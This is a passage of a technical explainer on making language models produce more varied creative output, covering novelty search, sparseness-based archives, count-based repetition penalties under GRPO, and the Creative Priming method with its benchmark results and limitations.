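Novelty search replaces the count with a measure of distance from earlier behaviour. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, developed it for evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions and makes altered copies of the best. The best are normally those closest to a goal, but a robot rewarded for getting near a maze's exit may stay in a dead end beside it. Lehman and Stanley found that rewarding only novelty worked significantly better than pursuing the goal in maze navigation and two-legged walking.

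As *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) describes it, the method typically compares each candidate with the current population and with an archive of earlier ones. *NOVELEAT* gives the usual score, called sparseness:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k recorded behaviours nearest to x. A candidate far from everything in the record scores highly. In the version that *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty* describes, a behaviour enters the archive only if its sparseness is above a threshold.

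A novelty reward for a whole set of prompts would also need a record of past answers, a measure of how far a new answer is from them, and a rule for adding answers to the record and removing them. Storing the record is easy, since a developer who cares about heroines' names needs only a running count of names. Measuring distance is harder because someone has to choose which features to compare, as with the set-level score across prompts described earlier.

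The archive rule also needs changing. Suppose two stories are at distance 0 if their heroines share a name and 1 otherwise, and k is 10. If the threshold admits only one story about Mara, a new story about Mara scores 0.9 whether earlier stories used the name once or 700 times. Wiegand explains in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* that in simplified versions the archive spreads out to cover the space while staying efficiently packed. Such an archive records what the search has found but not how often each thing occurs, which is needed to reduce repetition.

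A count has to give older stories less weight, because the policy changes. Suppose each new batch of stories gets 1 per cent of the weight, and the policy stops using Mara after giving the name to 70 per cent of its heroines. The recorded share takes 69 batches to fall to 35 per cent, and training keeps penalising the unused name during that time. Reducing the weight of older stories faster makes the count noisier. If the count covers only the current batch of 100 stories, a name given to 2 per cent of heroines will be missing from 13 per cent of batches.

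Another difficulty is specific to GRPO. If all eight stories for a prompt use the name Mara, all eight receive the same penalty, and subtracting the group's average cancels it. The policy then learns to avoid Mara only from groups in which another name appears. Subtracting a constant, as Song and colleagues did, would give all eight stories a negative signal. They note that this choice of baseline doesn't change the average update, so it cannot supply alternatives that the policy never samples.

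### Creative Priming

Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for language models. They start from what they call the creative paradox. When training reinforces a novel answer, the model gives that answer more often, so the answer stops being novel.

The paradox is a problem when the reward for novelty is fixed. If a joke earns credit for differing from last year's jokes, it still earns that credit after the model has told it a million times. A reward that falls as an answer becomes common removes the credit, as the earlier calculations showed. Reinforcing answers directly therefore doesn't have to defeat itself, but keeping the reward up to date is difficult.

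Albalak and colleagues instead train one model to advise another. A priming model reads the prompt and writes a primer, a few sentences on what to think about. A frozen response model then reads the prompt and the primer and writes the answer. During training, the priming model writes eight primers for each prompt, and the response model writes eight answers for each primer. GRPO then reinforces the better primers. A primer's reward is the product of six numbers between 0 and 1:

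- the average, over its answers, of quality multiplied by distance from eight answers that the original model wrote before training;
- how much its answers differ from each other;
- how much they differ from the answers that other primers for the same prompt produced;
- a language model's rating of the primer;
- how much the primer differs from the other primers for the same prompt;
- how much it differs from the primers for other prompts in the batch.

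Both models were versions of Qwen3-8B, and training used 21,075 open-ended requests. In testing, each method produced 64 answers to each of NoveltyBench's 100 prompts. The last column below shows how many answers were distinct from each other and passed two filters. To pass, an answer had to match the original model's average quality on that prompt, and its embedding had to be at least 0.2 away from those of all 64 of the original model's answers.

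| Method | Quality (0 to 100) | Distinct answers | Good, novel and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5 | 18.1 | – |
| Primers without training | 91.7 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| GRPO with embedding distance | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative Priming, no reward for distance from the original | 88.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| Creative Priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Creative Priming produced 22.8 answers that met every condition, compared with 16.4 for DARLING and 7.6 for a GRPO variant that multiplies quality by the average embedding distance within a group. DARLING and the GRPO variant also received a reward for distance from the original model. Using separate primers without training them achieved little, so most of the gain came from the training.

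The figure of 7.6 makes direct training look weaker than it is. It comes from groups of eight answers, and the same method reached 15.3 with groups of 32. The result fell to 9.7 with groups of 64, the number of answers per prompt that Creative Priming used to score its primers. Albalak and colleagues take the fall as evidence for the creative paradox. But they kept the other training settings fixed when they changed the group size, so the fall could also be due to settings that suited smaller groups.

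The trained primers also worked with models that weren't used to train them. In 64 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 2.8 distinct answers without primers and 28.5 with them, and the quality of its answers rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Primers raised the number of distinct answers from 2.8 to 18.4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 5.5 to 32.3 for GPT-5.4. Combining primers with Verbalized Sampling worked better than either alone, as Sonnet gave 10.1 good, novel and distinct answers with Verbalized Sampling, 16.8 with primers and 32.3 with both.

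### Whether primers escape the paradox

Some examples from Albalak and colleagues suggest that a primer can supply parts of the answer itself, although the researchers argue that the priming model learns a creative process and not particular products. One primer for a dad joke included a sample about someone who tried to build a time machine, and the resulting joke reused its sentence pattern for a man painting a wall. A primer for a time traveller's first impression suggested a carved wooden tablet glowing with blue light, and the answer described a carved obsidian tablet with pulsing strands of metal.

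If such a primer earns a high reward, training makes it more likely, and the glowing tablet may become common. The paradox would then apply to primers instead of answers. The terms that compare primers with each other counteract this, much as DARLING's reward does for answers. Some primers also had no effect. After a long primer about a specific person's awkward moment, the model still told the old joke about the scarecrow who was outstanding in his field.

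Of these training rewards, the comparison with primers for other prompts comes closest to rewarding diversity across prompts, but it still falls short because it compares primers rather than answers. Different advice for the lighthouse story and the heist can still produce two heroines called Mara without changing the reward.

The term also averages over the whole batch. With 256 prompts in a batch, each primer is compared with 2,040 others. If the eight primers for one other prompt are exact copies of it and the rest are all at a distance of 0.7, the average falls only from 0.7 to 0.697. The term therefore discourages generic advice that would fit any prompt, which is its stated purpose, but barely penalises an idea that recurs under a few prompts. Novelty search's nearest-neighbour distance would detect such copies much more easily.

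Training also keeps no memory of answers from one batch to the next. The only lasting record is a fixed set of answers from the original model, kept separately for each prompt. Albalak and colleagues suggest that later work could measure distance from the full history of a model's outputs, but they warn that this would complicate comparisons because every training run would build up a different history. All of their diversity scores compare answers to the same prompt, so it is unknown whether a primed model repeats names or plots across prompts.
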